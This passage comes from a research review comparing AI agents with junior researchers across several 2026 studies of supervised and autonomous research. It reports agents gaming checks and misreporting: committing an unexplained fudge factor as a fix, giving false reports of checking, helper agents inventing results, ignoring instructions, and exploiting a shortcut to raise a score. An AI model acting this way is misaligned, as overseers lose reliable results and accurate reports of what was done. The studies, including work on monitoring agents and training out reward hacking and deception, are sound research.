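To remove the remaining error, the agent tried different values of an extra number, found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%, and committed the change as a fix. The project's written rules forbade fudge factors, and this one would have given wrong predictions with different cosmological parameters. When Nguyen asked what the number stood for, the agent confirmed that it came from neither the theory nor the established program. The correct formula, which took three lines of code, replaced it.

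Nguyen writes that these interventions resembled advising a graduate student, but that a student who found 0.27 would have grown uncomfortable and eventually asked what it meant. Nguyen calls the ability the agent lacked *explanatory agency*, the capacity to question one's own approach unprompted and defend the answer.

This student is imaginary, and probably better than average, since the students Timmerman and colleagues scored were slow to consider alternative explanations. A real physics student could also spend months on a bad design. The stronger contrast is in how the agent reacted to advice, because a student whose supervisor says the whole approach may be wrong will usually at least look at the alternative.

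In both physics projects, the agent could act on a diagnosis almost immediately but did not reach the diagnosis alone. However, the log in Nguyen's study did not record who proposed each fix, so the division of credit relies partly on memory. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study could not show cases where the physicist's instinct would have been a worse guide than the agent's.

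### A student repeats an agent's work

Only one of these accounts includes a junior researcher who did the same job as the agent. In January 2026 Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, asked Claude Code to reproduce his 2020 paper on voting by mail and extend it with data from later elections. Hall explains in *The 100x Research Institution* that he then commissioned Graham Straus, a PhD student at UCLA, to do the update by hand without AI. Straus also checked the agent's code and data for mistakes.

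Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that the agent reproduced the original estimates exactly and correctly dated the adoption of a new voting system in 29 of 30 California counties. It got Imperial County wrong, a mistake Straus had also made at first because the official website was unclear. The agent's main new estimate was 0.003, compared with Straus's 0.004. The agent also left out several elections in Utah and Washington for no obvious reason. Straus and Hall think a person could easily have made the agent's small errors in this part of the work.

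The agent did much worse on the new analyses. It skipped a comparison that Hall had asked for, dropped a method that was important in the original paper, and crowded unrelated tests into one table with little explanation. Its text described one group of counties, but its code included others.

Straus also caught a problem that the agent had missed. Like the original paper, the agent dated each county's switch to postal voting by when the county adopted a particular state law. But from 2020 California sent every voter a ballot by mail, so that date no longer showed when postal voting began. When Straus corrected for this, the estimate rose from 0.004 to 0.009. The agent had applied the paper's definition accurately, but the definition was out of date. Straus is one student and knew whose work he was checking, but the pattern fits the physics cases.

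Other researchers describe the same division. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky, in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026), says that he can get a draft article in ten minutes from a dataset and its codebook. He expects the statistics to be right and the interpretation to be wrong. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to ask a student to run a quick experiment to see whether an idea was promising. He now gives that job to Claude Code but still supplies the idea himself.

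### The two profiles side by side

The table compares these reports with the measured and reported skills of junior researchers. The entries for agents come from a handful of projects that nobody scored on a common scale. The table also omits the most troubling difference, agents' false reports of checking, because raters in the student studies scored what people wrote without investigating whether they had done what they described.

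| Skill | Junior researchers | Closely supervised agents | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the literature and explaining why a question matters | Grows early; a relative strength | Good at combining papers, according to Schwartz; supervisors had already decided that the question mattered | Partly |
| Stating a testable hypothesis | Grows early, then levels off | Not tested | Unknown |
| Designing an experiment | Often ahead of other skills; undergraduates choose poor values to test | Sound when following an existing design, poor in new analyses | Partly |
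| Controls and replication | No clear gain over a year | Exact replication of published results; did not know which checks to make, but made them in minutes | Partly |
| Choosing data that would answer the question | Little or no gain over a year | Kept a definition that no longer measured postal voting | Yes |
| Connecting an experiment to the theory it tests | Missing in many undergraduates | Accepted a number with no meaning in the theory | Yes, with undergraduates |
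| Analysing data | Lags behind other skills | Fast and usually correct on standard methods | No |
| Drawing conclusions from data | Improves only with experience | Often wrong, according to Pepinsky | Yes |
| Seeing alternative explanations and limitations | Little or no gain over a year | Stayed with a failing design for 33 sessions, even after a prompt to reconsider | Yes, but more extreme |
| Presenting data | Little gain over a year | Quick, polished plots that needed corrections to labels; one misrepresented the uncertainty | Partly |
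| Laboratory technique | Learned mainly from postdocs and senior students | Not tested; the projects involved no physical work | Unknown |
| Choosing an original question | Supervisors name originality as a hurdle | People chose the questions; Schwartz reports a lack of taste | Yes, by report only |

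## What happens when an agent works on a research question alone?

How well an agent does research alone depends heavily on whether it can score its own work. In a 2026 study, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a measurable target, and it found methods that outscored the ideas of experienced researchers. In another study that year, the same model worked on an open question. It did the engineering without help, but experts firmly rejected the papers it wrote.

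An agent working alone has to notice for itself when it is going wrong. In the supervised physics projects, Schwartz and Nguyen stepped in when they saw the agent going wrong, so nobody learned whether it would eventually have recovered.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade what the agents wrote. In this setup, called a *shadow evaluation*, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

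Other developers have submitted machine-written papers to conferences for blind review, which is a weaker test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data stops resembling the old, and the alarm should go off only when accuracy falls.

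Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. It worked in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, where it could start helper agents, keep a research log, and check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a helper agent that was given only the finished document.

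The agents did the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete formatted papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. People intervened only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, add the sixth day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely problems had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

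The papers were still poor. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto (not the cosmologist) gave the alarm paper a 1. The agent in the alarm project had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Africa thought the five traits in the personality paper looked hand-picked. The agent in that project had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait largely by counting typical words, which could overstate its control over the trait.

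Nobody gave a PhD student the same question and six days, so these grades do not show that the agents are worse than junior researchers. Few students would write a successful NeurIPS paper that quickly, and the conference rejects most papers that experienced researchers submit. There were only two papers, and the graders knew a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The bug in OpenClaw forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working context. Even so, the two papers failed in similar ways.

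In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge another possible bias. They helped conceive the project, and they are known for their view that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively soon. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. The detailed record of how the agents worked is more useful than the grades for comparing the agents with students.

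### Which failures a student would share

The agents began much as the human authors had. Both reviewers found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agent retraced some ideas that experts had already tried, including signals that Viet Nguyen knew from experience do not work. Junior researchers also learn to frame a testable hypothesis early, according to Timmerman and colleagues.

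The resemblance may be partly due to the instructions, however. Kirgis and colleagues say the authors avoided hinting at promising paths. But the background notes for the alarm question listed features of these models that a detector could use, with a warning that ignoring them would waste information. Several of the agent's signals fit that list.

After this start, the agents' work went wrong in five ways, which Kirgis and colleagues identified from the logs.

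The agents showed poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They tested good hypotheses on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets and dropped them when they found nothing. Because they started with their most ambitious ideas, these weak tests eliminated the best ideas first. The agent in the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It was not supposed to start writing for 48 hours, but a helper agent could waive that rule if it judged that the first agent had explored enough.

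This failure is typical of junior researchers. The students Timmerman and colleagues scored improved little in a year at choosing data that would answer their question. Even the methodologists Tversky and Kahneman tested chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition.

**Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the points that the experts later made, including that the traits were hand-picked, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when a stronger experiment or a new framing of the question would have been better. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which recommended accepting some early drafts.

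A student with twenty comments to answer might well fix the easy ones and add a paragraph on limitations. But most students would ask someone for advice long before the fifteenth rejection, and these agents had no supervisor to ask.

**Failure to start again.** The agent in the alarm project considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It spent the remaining hundred-plus hours on a paper arguing that such an alarm was impossible. The assignment required a paper and gave no option to report failure, which may have encouraged this. The agents could start fresh helpers that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to begin again.

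Students also stay too long on failing projects, but it is unusual to give up promising ideas within hours and then spend days on the weak one that remains. A student could hardly do that, because testing six approaches would take weeks, leaving time for second thoughts and conversations with colleagues.

Both agents showed poor awareness of time and money. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have little idea of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from human writing, though they could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. Most students, by contrast, tend to run out of time while they still have things to fix.

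The agents showed instruction drift, acknowledging rules at the start and later ignoring them. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool. The likely cause is that a model can hold only a limited amount of text, so on long runs the scaffold condenses older material and loses details. A student might forget a rule too, but an intern who can run hundreds of experiments can usually keep to a page limit.

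Unlike Schwartz's agent, these agents did not pass off false results as real. Their helpers invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had been told to double-check, caught every case. One agent ran a fair test against a rival method and reported the result, even though it overturned the agent's main claim. Closely supervised agents may therefore not be dishonest in every setting, although a model change or the instruction to double-check could also explain the difference.

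To test whether the scaffold had caused these problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for the model. This agent also ran experiments that were too small, made no novel contribution and submitted a badly formatted draft. It did find a dataset with a real shift, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Like a student, it had used up most of its money by the time it had a candidate solution worth testing at scale.

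The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it covered one question, and the team spent less effort refining the second scaffold. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Companies have since released stronger models, so the results describe agents of mid-2026.

### Ten problems with a score

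Measurable targets gave very different results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of bad behaviour. Each run dealt with one behaviour and followed the same loop:

1. Four helper agents survey the research literature and write summaries of existing methods.
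2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, searches the web and picks a method to try.
3. The agent writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
4. A monitoring agent checks that the code matches the paper and breaks no rules, such as using test questions for training.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores it.
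6. The agent posts the result for the others and starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes about what it has tried.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. Each score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined three to five tests for each behaviour using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall.

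The agents improved the score for all ten behaviours, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Behaviour to reduce | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
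| Social bias | Lets someone's group shape what it writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

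For every behaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, as well as on the tests they were optimising for. Selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, though their check could miss a drop of about ten points.

People made the most important decisions before the agents began. They chose which behaviours to study and which tests would represent each one, and read examples to check that the tests were sound. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test for prompt injection. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but only 2.0% on one of the tests they had not seen, and it made the model worse on another. The agents were good at raising the scores they were given, so the results depended on whether people had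 chosen good tests.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas on seven behaviours. Chen and colleagues call them experienced, but 2.5 years is about the middle of a PhD, so this may be the closest available comparison between agents and relatively junior researchers on the same measurable target.

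The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

However, the study does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not improve their ideas. They described methods for the research team, which implemented them, but they never saw a score or had a second try. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. A person who learned that an idea had narrowly failed the check might have fixed it quickly, as the agents could.

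The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours lucky scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of five points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. The tests that the agents had never seen reduce the doubt about whether the methods work, but not the doubt about how far ahead of the human ideas they were.

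In a chart in Anthropic's published summary, the agents close 85% of the deception gap and human researchers close 20%. The chart compares the agents' best method, averaged over several runs, with the average of six people's ideas. According to the text beside it, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The two best ideas for deception were also closely related, since both trained the model to answer under pressure as it did without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples.

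Chen and colleagues also found that agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own. This casts doubt on the common belief that agents need someone else to choose their direction. In another test, five agents that each began with a different human idea explored more widely at first, but converged on the same approach within about 20 methods. These directions were only methods for reaching a goal that people had already set, so the result does not show that agents can choose goals.

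*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that human guidance helped. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of questions right and the fully trained model got 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean about 65% and a score of 0.97 about 79%.

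Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which started with the researchers' code, reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents' work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The agents did much better when people gave each one a different starting direction. Without this, they soon settled on a few similar approaches. People also worked to build a test that was hard to cheat, which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, overlooked when he wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in the research. On a mathematics version, for example, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct,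 which let them score well without solving the supervision problem.

A high score also did not guarantee a useful method. One of the best methods worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Anthropic's model with its production training software, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They think they may not have adapted it well enough.

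### Does a checkable score explain the difference?

Whether a task had a score explains the agents' results better than its difficulty does. Agents made rapid progress on an open problem in AI safety but could not keep a paper to nine pages. If they were simply at the level of junior researchers, they should have done well on easy research tasks and badly on hard ones. The score explanation is more convincing because the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other.

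A score helps because it reduces the need for research taste. An agent that can test a method in half an hour can try 150 and keep the best one, so it needs only reasonable ideas and a trustworthy score. In the personality and alarm projects, a failed experiment could mean that the idea was bad or that the test was too small, and the agents had to judge which. Other studies have directly tested whether agents can pick good ideas without trying them.

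But the two studies differed in more than the score:

- **Scaffold.** Chen and colleagues had five agents share results, restarted each one regularly with notes, and enforced the rules with a monitor. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to manage a single long project themselves. A page limit and a spending limit are easy to check, but these agents still mishandled them, so an available check helps only if the agent or its scaffold acts on it.
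- **Standard of success.** Chen and colleagues compared new methods with an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a top conference. The sycophancy method counted as a success after closing 26% of the gap. Nobody asked whether it would make a good paper.
- **Time needed for each test.** Chen and colleagues limited training to about half an hour. Some research questions need experiments that run for weeks, and an agent could not try 150 answers to those even if it had a perfect score.

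The alarm project also had a measurable outcome, which was how well the alarm separated harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. The agent's final method scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent could have tried to raise its score on real changes, but it lacked the judgment to see that the real data mattered more. In the other study, people had made that choice of evidence for the agents.

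A direct test would give two groups of agents the alarm question with the same scaffold and budget. One group would also get a fixed collection of realistic datasets and a score. If that group did much better, the score would be the main cause. If both did badly, the cause would be something else, perhaps how agents manage long projects.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a possible counterexample. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no ideas or score. In a few weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part of this work they have checked.

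That is more than one would expect from the failed NeurIPS papers. But the two researchers do not claim that all the work is correct or new, and a full review would take months. Some of the results also had formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Theory may therefore be a middle case, where agents can often check whether a result is correct but not whether it matters. The two studies also set different standards. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that much of the output looks like ordinary incremental work, which an agent could do well and still fall short of what a top conference requires.

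### Creativity, judgment or premature commitment

The collaborators on the shadow evaluations disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgment or reasoning, and others what they call *epistemic lock-in*, meaning that an agent commits to a view too early and cannot revise it in light of later evidence. Kirgis and colleagues describe the problem as weak creative problem-solving because the task required creative problem-solving, but they acknowledge that this interpretation is disputed.

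Both experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, which is evidence against a general lack of creativity. An agent could still be good at opening ideas, which the literature often suggests, and bad at inventing a way around an unexpected result. The evidence for poor judgment is stronger. The agents accepted weak tests, treated major criticisms as minor, and mostly rated their own papers "weak reject" when the experts' verdicts were harsher. Lock-in would explain why they kept revising the same paper despite repeated bad reviews.

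Researchers could test the three explanations by stopping an agent after its early ideas fail and giving the question, with a list of those failures, to a fresh agent. If lock-in is the problem, the new agent should do much better, because it isn't committed to an earlier idea. If creativity is the problem, it should run out of ideas at about the same point. If judgment is the problem, it should produce new ideas but reject them after tests that are again too small.

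The cause matters because lock-in might be easy to fix with a scaffold that restarts the agent regularly, whereas poor judgment would probably persist in each new session. When Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example. So a different model in a fresh session made the same mistake of trusting too little evidence, which suggests that poor judgment is the cause. But this is only one case, and seven of the twelve collaborators had predicted before the runs that creativity and judgment would be the main cause of any failure, so they may have been more likely to see poor judgment.

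## How well do agents choose between research ideas, compared with people?

The best AI models now beat human experts at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed and every experiment returns a score. They do much worse at judging which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. In the main test of this, most models agreed with researchers about as often as expected by chance. None of these tests scores junior researchers separately, so they don't show whether agents lack taste in the way that students do.

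When an agent runs a whole project, it is hard to tell whether a bad paper came from a bad idea or a weak experiment. Tests of how well agents choose ideas avoid this problem by leaving out the execution or by having the same system carry out all the ideas.

### Judging proposals that nobody has carried out

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as human researchers. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. The test used only the model-written proposals, of which 135 remained after several rounds of filtering, three for each of 45 questions.

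Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three proposals, first alone and then with a partner, when they discussed their disagreements and could change their scores. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after the discussion. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. A model reads both proposals and estimates how likely it is that the researcher preferred the first.

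Each researcher's preference agreed 77% of the time with scores from people who had not taken part in the same discussion, which gives an estimate of how well a person would do. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched it 41% of the time.

The researchers needed this filtering because they often disagreed when they worked alone. Two people who read the same proposals separately agreed 53% of the time. Transcripts of the discussions show some of the reasons. In 17% of disagreements one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease.

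In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion between two partners raised their agreement with other researchers, but averaging the partners' solo scores left it about the same. Averaging helped a great deal in DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study. Perhaps one reader of a proposal often knows something that the other doesn't, and can pass it on only through discussion. Baig and colleagues' samples are small, though, with between 44 and 70 comparisons in each condition.

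### What 60% on 92 pairs means

Random guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. Fable 5 got 60% right, or about 55 pairs, which is 1.9 standard deviations above that average. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26.

That would be fair evidence if Baig and colleagues had tested only Fable 5, but they tested 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the odds that at least one would reach 60% would be roughly even, and their scores would typically fall between about 40% and 60%. The headline results look almost exactly like guessing, with scores from 41% to 60% and an average of 52%.

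Some signs suggest that Fable 5 had a little research taste. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by as much in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, when it could see those questions. People agreed with one another on 76% of such pairs, and with so few pairs, the seven-point gap could easily be chance.

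Most of Fable 5's shortfall came from the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. It got only 31% of these right when it could see the question. The instructions told both the researchers and the models to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question, but many models still preferred the proposal that answered it more directly. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. The errors look more like following an assignment too closely than not knowing what makes research good.

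The human figure of 77% is uncertain too. It comes from 85 pairs, because the other seven were ties, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly because the filters raised agreement among the same ten people, so 77% is probably a little too high. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without them, only 52 pairs remain, human agreement falls to about 70%, and Fable 5 gets 62%. But on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, human agreement was 83%, as Baig and colleagues report in their summary.

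On the full set, people do seem to be ahead, since a gap of 17 points is about two and a half times its standard error. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because a model loses a mark whenever the researcher is the one who is wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

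agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that a researcher picks the better proposal with a probability, *a*, of about 0.87. A model that picks the better proposal with probability *m* agrees with such a researcher with probability *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *a*). Fable 5's agreement is 60%, so on these assumptions it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with about 87% for a researcher.

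By the same formula, the researchers' 53% agreement before they talked implies that each was picking the better idea about 62% of the time, which is close to Fable 5's rate. The comparison favors Fable 5, because the 53% includes close calls that the filters later removed, leaving it an easier set. Still, the result supports only the conclusion that Fable 5 does worse than researchers who have discussed the ideas with a colleague, which the models had no chance to do.

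### What the judges valued and the models did not

Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was newer and which would be easier to complete. They then compared these answers with the models' and the researchers' preferences.

Fable 5's judgments of importance had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, but only 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Its judgments of novelty correlated less with its own preferences (0.12) than with the researchers' (0.36). Four other leading models showed much the same pattern. The models could often tell which proposal was more novel, and the researchers tended to prefer that one, but the models gave novelty almost no weight when they chose.

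*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work that found something similar in peer review, where model-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers. Junior researchers could have the same fault. Timmerman and colleagues found that students learn early to explain why a question matters, and they may do so before they know the literature well enough to see that someone has already answered it. The models apparently could detect this, at least roughly, so their problem is in how they weigh the information.

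It is also possible that the models are right and the researchers care too much about novelty. TASTE cannot settle this, because nobody carried out the proposals.

A small trial suggests that people can find good ideas among those that models produce. In December 2025 the team had a model write 40 proposals, picked the best two by hand and entered them in the real selection round for the Fellows Program. The judges did not know that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Placing in the middle among proposals by professional researchers is respectable, but that result depended on people choosing the proposal, and they also chose the one that came last.

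### Choosing experiments towards a fixed goal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) of P-Zero Research tested a different part of taste. They fixed the research problem and measured how well models and people chose experiments to solve it.

The person or model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Neither the agent nor the instructions reveal whether a human or a model is in charge. The person or model then decides what to try next. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100, a processor made for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar example, in which the goal is to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a messy collection of web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them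 predicts good text as accurately as possible.

They measured taste by how much computing each chooser needed:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach it

If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. When two attempts end at different scores, the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower one. The multiplier works as a measure of taste because choosing badly wastes hours on experiments that lead nowhere.

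Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant research. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard and gave each model six attempts.

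Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, where 1 means equal to the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also scored above the experts, but their margins include 1, so they may be no better. The comparison is demanding because it sets a model's typical attempt against the best of about three people on each task. The model's attempts cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

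In other respects, this result is less impressive than it sounds. Opus 5.5 improved on a naive starting solution by only about 14% more than the expert did. Such a small lead can still be worth many hours of work, because progress slows as a task goes on. There were also only eight tasks, and results on them often differed by more than a factor of ten. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, though excluding that task for everyone hardly changed its result.

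Jaffe and Sherburn also read some of the transcripts, and found that the best people were more careful about noise. In their first experiment, the strongest human experts reran the same thing to measure how much its score varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also trusted tests that were too small, and students in the rubric studies made no clear gain over a year in controls and replication. On this one point agents and juniors look alike, although Jaffe and Sherburn's observation comes from selected transcripts and compares the models with the strongest people.

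Another model classified the final solutions by originality, from tuning an existing recipe to adding a component that appears nowhere in the literature. It put none of the 540 solutions by models in the most original category, and none of those by human experts, most of which combined known methods. The tasks evidently did not require new ideas, so the results don't show whether the models would have come up with any.

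### Taking away the score

The agents in the shadow evaluations might have done better with a score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar comparison in reverse. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method, validation data and scores from the model and left everything else the same. They told the model that there would be a final score but not how it would be calculated.

Opus 5's multiplier on those tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, so both models became roughly half as efficient. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never worked without the score, so they might have slowed down just as much.

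Both models sensibly built their own test sets. Opus 5, the newer model, often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the real test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5 was better at choosing its own evidence, but someone had still chosen the problem and told it roughly what a good answer would do.

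### Choosing among their own ideas

In TasteVal a person picks the problem, and in TASTE a person's opinion decides which idea is better. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed the experiments as well as choosing between them. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were given seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold set in advance, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents.

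A separate agent then tried to run every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones, with at most 45 minutes on one processor. Three models judged the results. The design shows what happened to the ideas an agent would have dropped, which researchers almost never learn about the ideas they drop themselves.

The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. A later review found that 73 of these (about 18% of all the experiments) also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Most of the rest checked the paper's claims or took its next obvious step. On one paper, every agent and team from the four larger models wrote down the same first experiment, a check of one argument.

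The agents were much less useful at ranking experiments. An agent's top-ranked experiment out of five was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke found that the experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by three percentage points, with a margin of error from 8 points behind to 15 points ahead, and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

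The agents may still have taste, since they may write down the idea they think is best first. The formal ranking would then only repeat that judgment. A less flattering explanation is that obvious ideas come to mind first. The agents' first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for their fifth. The model judges also favored obvious experiments, which would make the agents' first choices look better than they were. In Schunn and Anderson's study, many undergraduates also started with whatever came first, the variable at the top left of the screen.

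Proposing an experiment also didn't measurably help an agent predict its result. Kanke compared each agent with a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five plans. He scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The agents averaged 0.192, and their difference from the fresh copies was not distinguishable from zero. The average forecast of six models did slightly better, at 0.179, much as the average expert forecast did in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

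rTaste's main weakness is that it includes no people. Models wrote all the ratings, two of the three judges were also among the six models tested, and the judges had seen the results before they rated an experiment's value. No one knows whether a researcher's favourite among five of her own ideas would do better than the one she thought of first. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had no strong reason to rank them carefully.

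### Why one model can pass one test and nearly fail another

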